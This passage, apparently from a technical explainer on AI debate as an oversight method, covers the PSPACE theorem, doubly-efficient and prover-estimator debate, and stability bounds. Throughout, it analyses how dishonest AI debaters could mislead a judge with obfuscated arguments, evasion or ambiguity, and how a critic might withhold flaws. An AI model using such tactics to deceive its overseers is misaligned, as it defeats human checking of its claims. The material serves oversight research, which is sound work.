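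The PSPACE theorem for debate relativises, because the game is the same however the oracle works. The debaters choose their values as before, and the judge consults the oracle only when it evaluates the ending.

Counting oracle queries, as in doubly-efficient debate, makes more sense here than counting bits. An ordinary gate has two inputs, but a gate that stands for a person's judgement has one for every bit of the passage the person must read.

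With competing debaters, a judge can even decide problems beyond PSPACE. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues recount, Barnes and Christiano extended debate to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may have an exponentially long proof. In their version, the critic can question separate copies of the proposer that cannot see one another's answers. The copies must agree on a single proof, and the judge sees only the small part where the critic has found a mistake or a contradiction.

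### Perfect debaters and a perfect judge

The PSPACE theorem assumes that each debater always finds its best move. In the debate about the 100-bit program, an honest proposer may have to know the contents of the memory after 2⁹⁹ steps, and computing them would take 20 trillion years at a billion steps per second, whereas a liar can write down any 100 bits. If the critic cannot do the computation either, it may have to guess correctly which half is false 100 times in a row. Obfuscated arguments can cause the same problem even when they are much shorter.

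Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. They expect AI systems' advantage over people to come mainly from having learned more about the world. If they are right, the theorem is little help in predicting which questions debate will settle in practice, though it still shows that the judge's limited computing power need not be the obstacle.

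Halving also requires a program that runs the same way every time. If some steps depend on chance, or on a person who might answer differently next time, there is no single correct midpoint for the honest debater to report. Later protocols needed a separate way to handle this.

The other assumption is that the judge never misjudges an ending. In the three-variable game, suppose the judge gets one of the eight endings wrong and thinks the formula is false when x and y are true and z is false. The proposer's winning plan began by setting x to true. Now the critic can respond by setting y to true, and the judge will rule against the proposer whichever value the proposer picks for z. The proposer still loses if it sets x to false, so one misjudged ending is enough to make the judge answer the whole question wrongly. Random play would reach that ending one time in eight, but the critic can make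 the mistake decide the game every time.

Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. If not, they propose taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. But a majority vote won't correct a bias that most judges share, and perfect debaters will find the questions where that bias matters. UK AISI lists systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness of debate, and asks whether the critic in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit it. Errors may also do damage during training, where Lechner and colleagues find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers.

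## Debaters with limited computing power

In the halving debate behind the PSPACE theorem, a critic with limited computing power may be unable to tell which half of the computation is false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people debating in ordinary language could exploit this deliberately, and said they had no fix.

### Debates about physics problems

Their team had people debate physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could evade questions, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. The team found rules against these tricks. For example, a debater could deal with ambiguity by questioning a copy of its opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. With human debaters,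 a teammate who had read only the early part could stand in for the copy.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, a few of which are wrong. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, though both may know that the conclusion is false. The honest critic can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and the step the judge examines is almost always right.

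The team thought it could construct such an argument for every physics question it had studied. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure on both assertions. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

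This is only a demonstration, because the team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the prover-estimator paper that the strategy emerged naturally, and they suspect that debaters would come to use it in some settings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, still lists the problem as unsolved.

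### One false claim among a thousand

Suppose the proposer claims that 8,633 is prime. The claim is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. A number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, here about 92.9, so the proposer can split the claim into three: there is no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 62, and none from 63 to 92. Only the last is false, which the critic can discover by trying the divisions.

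If the number instead has 617 digits and is the product of two large secret primes, and the debaters split the range into 1,000 intervals, exactly one sub-claim is again false. The critic can quickly establish that the number is not prime by using a test that does not find a factor. For example, every odd prime N divides 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1. Since 15 does not divide 2¹⁴ − 1, it cannot be prime, and this calculation does not involve its factors, 3 and 5. But anyone who could reliably name the interval with the factor could factor the number by repeating the method on smaller and smaller intervals. If neither debater can factor numbers of this size, the critic has to guess. Its first guess is right one time in a thousand, and the debaters must then split the interval many more times before the judge can check a single division.

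The critic could object that one of the sub-claims must be false, even though it cannot tell which. The judge cannot simply reward this objection, because a dishonest critic could raise it against any long, correct argument. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge finds no error in the steps it checks and hears the critic insist that there is one somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long. Two of these arguments had about 30 questions each when less than half written out, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident in an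 answer to favour the honest side. An expert may sense from experience that the dishonest approach is a messy way to tackle the problem, but cannot easily turn that impression into an argument a layperson can check.

The method also works for any false claim F in formal logic. The proposer chooses a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then splits F into "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The proposer can split each of them in a similar way, so that a true statement produces two true ones and a false statement produces one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

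The PSPACE argument fails for debaters with limited computing power because, although a false claim still has a false part, the critic may not choose it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in MA, not all of PSPACE. MA is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may use randomness and has to be right only with high probability. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument.

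A reader of their post suggested that both sides write out a detailed argument at the start, in language the judge understands. Each side could then quote unsupported passages from the other's argument. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

### Writing out the whole computation

Doubly-efficient debate is a formal version of this idea. The name refers to the honest debater and the judge, who both have to be efficient. Suppose the task is to follow a set of instructions that takes T steps, such as checking a contract clause by clause. Each step is either an ordinary calculation or a question to the judgement oracle, which for now always gives the same answer to the same question. The protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper has three steps:

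1. The proposer writes down the result of every step, including its prediction of each human answer.
2. The critic names an entry that it says is wrong, and lists the earlier entries on which that one depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and redoes that one step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement. The critic wins if the entry is wrong, and the proposer wins if it is right.

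Suppose the instructions are to count the clauses a lawyer would object to. If the proposer wrongly records that clause 3 is fine, the critic points to that entry and the judge asks a lawyer about the clause. If the proposer records the objection but leaves it out of the count, the judge only has to do the addition.

An obfuscated argument cannot succeed here, because the critic can carry out all the instructions itself and compare its results with the proposer's. If the final answer is wrong, the first entry where the two differ does not follow from the entries before it, and the critic can find that entry however much computing power the proposer has. The protocol resembles the one in which the critic gives the address of a faulty gate, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the debaters' work and count the questions put to people.

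The halving debate also works under these conditions. The critic can run the instructions from each midpoint the proposer reports, because it now has enough computing power for T steps. Limiting the length of the computation therefore makes the PSPACE argument work again without changing the rules.

In the table of bounds, S is the memory the computation uses, *l* is the length of the longest question to the oracle, and K is a measure of sensitivity explained below. O(T log T) means at most a fixed multiple of T log T.

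| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judgement queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Whole computation written out | O(T log T) | O(*l* log T) | O(1) |
| Whole computation, noisy judgement | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) | O(K²) |

The logarithm appears because specifying one of T steps takes about log₂ T bits. Ignoring constant factors, a contract check with a million steps and questions of up to 5,000 bits requires about 20 million operations from an honest debater, about 100,000 from the judge, and one answer from a person.

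Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to tasks where the proposer must also come up with something, such as a research plan. The proposer writes down the plan and a justification, then every step of checking them. The bounds apply only to the checking, not to the time it takes to think of a good plan.

### When people give different answers

People often disagree, so the more realistic version treats each answer from the oracle as coming from a randomly chosen person. The correct answer to the whole question is "yes" if following the instructions leads to "yes" with probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3.

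Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and the proposer reports that 75% of people would say that a certain study has one. The debate then has to settle whether the study counts as flawed:

1. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. Suppose the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81.
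2. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.43.
3. This is no more than 0.75, so the study counts as flawed for the rest of the debate. Above 0.75, it would have counted as sound.
4. The critic can stop the debate and challenge the figure of 75%. The judge then puts the question to many people, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

If the critic never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict. As long as one debater chooses its number at random, the result of step 2 is random, whatever the other debater does. Each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy of its opponent, so neither can see the other's number before choosing its own. The proposer therefore cannot choose the outcome of the draw, although it can still misreport a probability.

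The protocol tolerates small misreports, which can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every judgement probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K × δ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population. Suppose 1,000 people would all answer "no" to some question, but the proposer reports a 0.1% chance of "yes" for each of them. If the instructions are to pick one person at random and report the answer, the chance of a final "yes" rises from 0 to only 0.1%, so K is about 1. If the instructions are to report whether an odd number of people say "yes", the chance rises from 0 to 43%, and K is about 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for a result this sensitive is almost meaningless, because ordinary sampling errors would ruin it anyway.

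The proof also depends on the Lipschitz condition. When the critic lets small misreports pass, the debate proceeds as if the proposer had been honest about a slightly different group of people, and the condition guarantees that this group would have led to nearly the same answer. An honest proposer then wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is "yes", and a dishonest one wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is "no". Taking the majority of 101 debates lowers the chance of a wrong verdict to about 2%.

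The number of queries grows as K² because estimating a share to within about 1/K takes on the order of K² answers. Ignoring constant factors, the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

This is awkward for contracts, the paper's motivating example. If a contract passes only when all 1,000 clauses are judged acceptable, a 0.1% error rate on each clause makes a sound contract fail 63% of the time. K is then about 1,000, and by the paper's formula the judge needs about 20 trillion answers to settle one challenge, compared with about 20 million when K is 1. Most of this increase can be avoided if the instructions call for asking 21 people about each clause and taking the majority answer. K then falls below 5, provided people agree about every clause. That still means up to 500 million answers per challenge, so the protocol would need much smaller constants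 before anyone could use it as written.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gets by with a single prover when a computation tolerates some wrong answers from the oracle.

### What the computer has checked

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* formalizes the noisy protocol and its proof in Lean. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

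Lean has checked the honest side's promised advantage against any opponent and the number of oracle queries each player makes. The formalization counts only queries, not other running time or memory use. It also takes its random draws from an outside source, so Lean has not checked the procedure in which the debaters add their numbers. That part of the proof is short and easy to check by hand. The constants in Lean differ from those in the paper, which advises readers to trust the Lean ones. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger in one respect, because it requires the computation to be insensitive to small errors only on the question being debated, not on every possible question.

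Lean cannot check whether real people's answers vary independently, as the oracle's do. The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict people's answers extremely accurately. In the proof, the honest proposer reports each probability to within 1/1200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, even when K is 1. A model is unlikely to predict with that precision how many people would find fault with a particular caffeine study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol could work if debaters could predict human judgement only approximately, or if the oracle were wrong about some questions.

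In the paper's account of deployment, the two models still debate after training, but people no longer answer the judge's questions. The user trusts the proposer's output unless the critic objects, which is safe only if the critic still reports the flaws it finds.

### The cost of writing everything down

In the earlier debate about a code change, nobody had to explain the undisputed parts of the code. In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer must document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The judge still reads only a tiny part of this documentation, but both debaters have to go through all of it.

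For a code change this may be acceptable, since AI systems can produce documentation easily. It is a more serious problem when a model relies on shortcuts it has learned from data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up post to the paper, considers a model that reaches an answer in a small number of steps, each of which a person could accept only after a long explanation. If there are 1,000 steps and each explanation takes another 1,000, writing everything out takes a million steps. Debaters who expand only the step they disagree about need 2,000. With four levels of explanation, the figures are a trillion and 4,000.

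The post accepts that, because human judgement is itself a computation, a version that people can check should be at most polynomially longer than the model's own. But it notes that the polynomial could be *n*¹⁰⁰, which is more steps than anyone could write down even for *n* = 10.

Expanding only the disputed step brings back the original problem. The proposer can include steps whose answers neither debater knows and confidently state an answer to each. If one answer is wrong, the critic again has to guess which. The theorem for doubly-efficient debate avoids this by assuming that the debaters can work out every entry.

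The post also discusses a way the critic might expose such bluffing. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the proposer. If the copy claims that none of the intervals contains a factor, the critic, which knows the factors, can prove it wrong. But the copy could say that it doesn't know. A reader raised this objection, and the reply was that nobody yet knew how to formalise the assumption that the invented problem is as hard as the original.

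For some kinds of problem, the critic cannot invent a suitable example. In one type of cryptographic puzzle, the solver receives a random string and must find a second string such that scrambling the two together gives a result that starts with many zeros. Making up such a puzzle with a known solution is about as hard as solving one. Prover-estimator debate, published the following year, requires the critic only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, not to find the false one.

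## Breaking a claim into parts that tolerate error

A flaw that nobody can locate does the most damage when one wrong part can overturn the whole argument. The claim that a 617-digit number is prime fails if any one of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. A claim that rests on a clear majority of research papers fails only if many of those papers are wrong. In that case, a critic who checks a few at random will probably find a wrong one. Two debate protocols depend on this difference.

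### Trees and aggregators

Li and colleagues illustrate this with their AI social scientist, which now has to defend a statistical modelling assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. With 99 papers, the claim splits into 99 sub-claims of the form "this paper is correct and supports the assumption". The aggregator, the rule for combining the answers, is a majority vote, so the claim is true if at least 50 sub-claims are true.

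An aggregator takes a claim, its q sub-claims and a yes-or-no answer to each sub-claim, and returns an answer to the claim. It must return the right answer whenever all q sub-claim answers are right. It may also reject the way a debater split the claim, for example because people cannot easily tell whether the sub-claims settle the claim, and that debater then loses.

A decomposition tree repeats the splitting until every leaf is a single question for the judgement oracle. Whether a paper is correct might depend on 99 checks, for example, and each of those on 99 more. With three levels of splitting, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The proposer writes out only the parts that the debate reaches.

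If the aggregator is a majority vote over the papers in a field, it returns the wrong answer when most of them share a mistake, however carefully anyone checks which papers support what. The theorems below take the aggregator as given, so people have to be confident that it is right before the debate starts.

### Estimating instead of searching

In prover-estimator debate, the critic does not have to find the flaw. It estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the proposer earns rewards by showing that an estimate is wrong. Let d be the depth of the tree and ρ a limit on how sensitive the argument may be to errors. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate goes like this:

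1. The proposer answers the main question. The critic states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces an answer, and the proposer receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its own answer.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims. These can depend on one another, so the critic can say that exactly one of a thousand is false.
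4. A random draw with these probabilities answers every sub-claim, and the aggregator combines the answers into 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If the proposer said "too low", it receives this number minus the critic's earlier probability, multiplied by a stake. If it said "too high", it receives the opposite amount, and if it said "about right", nothing.
5. The proposer picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
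6. Once the current claim is a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The stake is 1/ρᵈ in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 when the judge answers. The critic receives the opposite of what the proposer receives. At the leaf, a copy of the proposer that has not seen the rest of the debate supplies the evidence, so the proposer can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

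### Why an honest proposer gets paid

Suppose there is one level of splitting, ρ is 4, and the proposer correctly claims that 66 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption. If the critic is also honest, it gives the claim a probability of 100%, and the proposer receives 1/16 from the first draw and nothing afterwards.

A dishonest critic could say 50%, which halves the proposer's average reward from the first draw to 1/32. The proposer replies that 50% is too low. If the critic then gives honest probabilities for the papers, the majority comes out as "yes" and the proposer earns 1/4 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/8. To prevent this, the critic has to doubt the papers so much that the majority fails half the time. Seventeen papers must fail for the number of supporting papers to drop from 66 to below 50, so the critic must misstate at least one paper's probability by about 13 percentage points. The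 proposer picks that paper, the judge confirms that it supports the assumption, and the proposer earns about 0.13. Whichever option the critic chooses, the proposer averages about 0.16 in total, more than twice what it would have received from an honest critic.

Now suppose only 50 papers support the assumption. The assumption is still true, but one failed paper would overturn it. The critic can make the majority fail half the time by misstating each of the 50 probabilities by one percentage point. The proposer then earns only 0.01 from the judge's answer and about 0.04 in total, which is less than 1/16, so the critic gains by lying.

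The stability condition rules this out. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever the critic's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the aggregator returns the wrong answer with probability at most ρ × ε. In a deeper tree, suppose the critic misstates the main claim's probability by e. It can delay its loss by misstating some sub-claim by at least e/ρ, then some sub-claim of that one by at least e/ρ², and so on. The errors shrink by at most a factor of ρ per round while the stake grows by a factor of ρ, so whenever the critic stops lying, it loses at least e/ρᵈ, which is more than the e/ρᵈ⁺¹ it gained from the first draw.

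### Why an honest critic can keep up

The critic has the harder job when the proposer lies, because the proposer may have built an obfuscated argument. For example, the proposer might claim that none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor of the 617-digit number. Both debaters know that the number is not prime, but neither knows where its smaller factor is. An honest critic can give the main claim a probability of zero and say that exactly one interval contains a factor, with every interval equally likely to be the one. Each interval then has a 99.9% chance of being free of factors, but the chance that all of them are is zero. The two sets of estimates therefore agree, and the proposer earns nothing from comparing them.

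The proposer still has to pick an interval and say whether the critic's 99.9% is too low or too high. Suppose the judge could check that interval directly. If the proposer says "too low", it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages zero. "Too high" also averages zero. To do better, the proposer would have to know something about where the factor is.

The critic is in a similar position to a weather forecaster who cannot predict rain. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster can say 30% every day, and only someone who has noticed a pattern the forecaster missed can expect to win bets against that forecast. The proof for prover-estimator debate uses this idea in a procedure that starts with a critic that considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever the proposer's own strategy provides a test that can tell the critic's estimates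 from the truth on average, the procedure adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. A standard result on this kind of step-by-step correction (online gradient descent) limits the number of adjustments to a multiple of 2𐞥/δ², where δ is the advantage the proposer may keep. The limit does not depend on how hard the sub-claims are.

As the adjustments need the right answers, nobody can carry them out, but they show that a critic of limited size exists. With v = 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the theorem has two parts:

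- **Completeness.** Suppose that on all but a fraction γ of questions the proposer can answer every sub-claim it creates, and that on all but a fraction γ its splits are ρ-stable. Then an honest proposer averages at least v against any critic on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions.
- **Soundness.** For every proposer, there is a critic against which the proposer averages at most v times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus an error η. The critic is a circuit with on the order of q × 2³𐞥 × n × d²/η² gates, each of which can consult the proposer's strategy, for questions of length n.

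Soundness doesn't need stability, so an honest critic can also defeat a fragile argument for a false claim.

"Similar cost" is a loose description. If each claim splits into three sub-claims decided by majority, and there are three levels, ρ is 1.5 when all the sub-claims hold. If η is 1% of v, the formula then gives about 3.5 billion gates for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. With 99 sub-claims per split, the factor 2³𐞥 alone is above 10⁸⁹. A trained critic may need far fewer gates than this bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading the critic's estimates from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes a version trained with language models.

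The critic also needs access to what the proposer knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. In the example with 1,000 intervals, the proposer could pick the interval that contains the factor, say that 99.9% is too high and collect 0.999, even though it lied about the number being prime. Irving answered that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the critic should be able to see the proposer's reasoning or context. If the proposer is a much stronger model, he expects it to find arguments that the critic cannot defend against.

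### The mistake in the earlier preprint

The earlier preprint's faulty definition of stability used the critic's *conditional* probabilities, meaning its probability for each paper given the answers drawn for the papers before it. The July 2026 version uses separate probabilities, and the 66 papers show why the difference matters.

Suppose the critic may doubt each supporting paper by at most 10 percentage points, whatever it has said about the others. The critic then cannot make many papers likely to fail together, and the chance that 17 or more fail is about one in 5,000. By this measure the argument is extremely stable. But if the limit applies only to each paper considered separately, the critic can claim a 39% chance that 17 papers, chosen at random, all fail together, and that otherwise none fails. The 17 might, for example, have used the same faulty dataset. Each paper is still only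 10% likely to fail, but the majority fails 39% of the time.

A proposer who challenges one paper will find an error of only 10 points, although the critic has moved the main claim by 39 points. The corrected definition covers this case. The old one did not, because once a few papers have failed, the next is much more likely to fail, and the conditional probabilities move by far more than 10 points. The 39-point shift is the largest the critic can achieve with errors of 10 points per paper, so the argument is 3.9-stable.

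### Barnes's reply

Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied to the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, and did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. Irving agreed. The corrected paper keeps the title, but its abstract now says the protocol mitigates the problem.

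Her reason was that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can guard against obfuscated arguments by distrusting every argument that might be one. The difficulty is still accepting the long, honest arguments that look the same to the judge, and the stability condition excludes many of them.

Barnes wrote that debate could still succeed if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are harder to construct than she and Christiano thought or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She said counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find, such as unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without ever seeing translated examples. However, she allowed that such cases might be uncommon, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won more often if they had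 used independent lines of evidence.

The other hope is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was if it had one. A mathematician who understands why a primality test works can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody has a comparable intuition for which interval contains a factor. Such a protocol could accept long and fragile arguments when the debaters would know which step was flawed, as with the lemma.

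Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would be able to see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

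Barnes also remarked that stability required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its sub-claims, which excludes any proof that needs all its steps. She was describing the original definition, which contained a mistake. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, in exchange for a smaller reward to the honest proposer. It no longer excludes such proofs outright, but the reward is then so small that debate has no advantage over checking every step.

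### Measuring how easily errors hide

Li and colleagues measure the sensitivity of an arbitrary aggregator with *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Let z be the answers the proposer claims for the q sub-claims. A set B of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing the answers in B reverses the aggregator's result. If the proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block.

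The fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under constraints that are also sums. Give every sensitive block a weight w(B) of at least zero, and

maximize the sum of all w(B), such that for every sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

The program measures how thinly one can spread errors that still overturn the result. For the 66 papers, spreading the weight evenly over all blocks of 17 gives 66/17, or about 3.88. Multiplying every weight by ε gives the probability with which the critic in the previous example named each block, keeping its doubt about each paper at ε. So a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, taken at the right answers, is at most ρ.

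Every linear program has a *dual*, a minimization problem with the same solution. Here it assigns a weight tᵢ of at least zero to each sub-claim instead of each block:

minimize the sum of all tᵢ, such that for every sensitive block B, the weights tᵢ of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

For the papers, give each of the 66 claimed supporters a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 nothing. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the supporters, so its weights add up to at least 1, and the total is again 66/17. No set of weights for the blocks can exceed this total:

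Σ w(B) ≤ Σ w(B) × (sum of tᵢ in B) = Σ tᵢ × (sum of w(B) over blocks containing i) ≤ Σ tᵢ.

Since both programs reach 66/17, that is the solution of each.

A critic can also use the dual to decide where to look, by picking sub-claim i with probability pᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ. Suppose a finding holds if the dataset is genuine and at least two of three analyses confirm it, and the proposer claims all four. The sensitive blocks are those that contain the dataset or two of the analyses. The best weights tᵢ are 1 for the dataset and 1/2 for each analysis, for a total of 2.5. The critic therefore checks the dataset 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If the finding is false, the critic picks a false sub-claim at least 40% of the time. A critic who chose evenly among the four would pick a false one only 25% of the time if only the dataset were false.

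### A critic that rolls dice

The protocol by Li and colleagues puts this to work. The proposer answers the main question, and each round then has three steps:

1. The proposer splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. It loses if the aggregator, given these answers, contradicts what it said about the current claim.
2. The critic solves the dual program for these answers. If the sensitivity is above the agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
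3. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random with the probabilities pᵢ, and the proposer must defend its answer to that sub-claim in the next round.

After d rounds the judge answers the remaining question. The proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

An honest proposer that can answer every sub-claim and stay within the limit never loses. If the proposer's first answer is wrong, it loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever it does. The proof goes down the tree one level at a time:

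1. Suppose the proposer is defending a wrong answer to the current claim. Let B be the set of sub-claims it has answered wrongly.
2. Replacing its answers in B with the right ones would make all the answers right, and the aggregator would then return the right answer to the current claim. It currently returns the wrong one. So B is not empty, and reversing the answers in B reverses the result, which makes B a sensitive block.
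3. By the constraint in the dual program, the weights tᵢ in B add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or the proposer would already have lost.
4. The critic therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and the proposer has to defend another wrong answer one level down.
5. After d levels, the proposer is defending a wrong answer to a leaf with probability at least (1/ρ)ᵈ, unless it has lost earlier. The judge's answer then contradicts it.

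It doesn't matter if the proposer knows which sub-claims are false and the critic doesn't, because the critic makes its random choices after the proposer has committed to its answers. This is a considerable advantage over prover-estimator debate, where a better-informed proposer could collect rewards while lying.

The critic has to solve the linear program, which is easy for a majority vote because all the papers count equally. But an arbitrary rule for 99 sub-claims could have up to 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, each with its own constraint, so the critic would need to exploit some structure in the rule.

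A single run of the protocol is unlikely to catch a lie, but debaters can repeat it many times, and a proposer who is right never loses. If each run catches a wrong answer with probability 1/N, catching it with 99% probability takes about 4.6 × N runs. The following figures assume a tree with three levels in which every split is the same kind.

| What the proposer claims at each split | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed | Runs for 99% detection |
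|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.88, rounded up to 4 | 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 hold, and all must hold | 1 | 99 | 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The judge answers one question per run, so in the first row the judge answers 293 questions instead of checking 970,299 leaves. In the last row, checking every leaf once would take less work than repeatedly drawing leaves at random.

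The debaters also do less work. In each run the proposer answers 3 × 99 = 297 sub-claims, or about 87,000 over 293 runs. For the same tree, doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from the judge, but both debaters would have to work through all 970,299 leaves. Deeper trees increase the savings but require more runs. At ten levels the tree has about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, and catching a lie with 99% probability takes about 4.8 million runs.

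These figures assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge made a random mistake on 1% of the leaves, an honest proposer would lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time, so a single loss would not prove that the proposer lied. One would have to compare loss rates instead, which would be 1% for an honest proposer and at least 2.5% for a lying one. Telling these rates apart reliably takes well over a thousand runs.

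### Why no protocol can ask much less

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for any given tree. They treat the critic and the judge as a single checker with unlimited computing power. The checker can see the whole tree and exchange any messages with the proposer, but it learns about human judgement only by asking the oracle about individual leaves. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks the oracle at most m questions, some other set of human judgements reverses the right answer to the main question but changes the checker's probability of accepting the claim by at most m/ρᵈ.

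To be right 99% of the time, the checker must accept a true claim at least 99% of the time and a false one at most 1% of the time, a difference of at least 98 percentage points. So m must be at least 0.98 × ρᵈ. For the three-level 66-of-99 tree, the minimum is 58 questions, about a fifth of the number the protocol uses. For a tree in which every sub-claim must hold, the minimum is about 951,000 questions, enough to cover nearly every leaf.

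The proof uses the first linear program to spread errors as thinly as possible. In the 66-of-99 tree, it selects 17 of the 66 supporting sub-claims at random, then 17 of the 66 below each of those, and then does the same one level down. This selects 4,913 of 287,496 candidate leaves, and reversing them overturns the main claim. Any given leaf has less than a 2% chance of being selected. If the checker asks 20 questions, some choice of the 4,913 leaves gives it at most a 34% chance of asking about a reversed leaf. When it asks about none of them, it gets the same answers it would have received if the claim had been true.

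The count includes the critic's own questions, such as those it answers by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate therefore does not contradict the theorem, even though the judge answers only one question. The questions at the leaves must also differ, since a thousand copies of one question need only one answer.

The most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so an answer about one leaf gives no information about any other. The proof of IP = PSPACE fails under the same restriction. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the box in the way that proof requires, because one would more or less have to read the code that implements human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help, or whether a protocol could exploit the proposer's computational limits. Real debaters do not learn about leaves one by one. A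 programmer who understands a design can often say which module a bug must be in before reading any of it. The theorem does not apply to a critic with such knowledge, and Barnes's second hope, a protocol for arguments whose flaws the debaters would recognise, would have to use it.

### What stability costs

Neither protocol helps with long proofs. A proof of 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, can be split in half repeatedly until each part is a single step. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, so over ten levels the sensitivities multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is the number of steps. Splitting the proof into more parts at each level gives the same product. Many claims that matter for oversight also require every part to be right, such as the claim that no line in a code change contains a backdoor.

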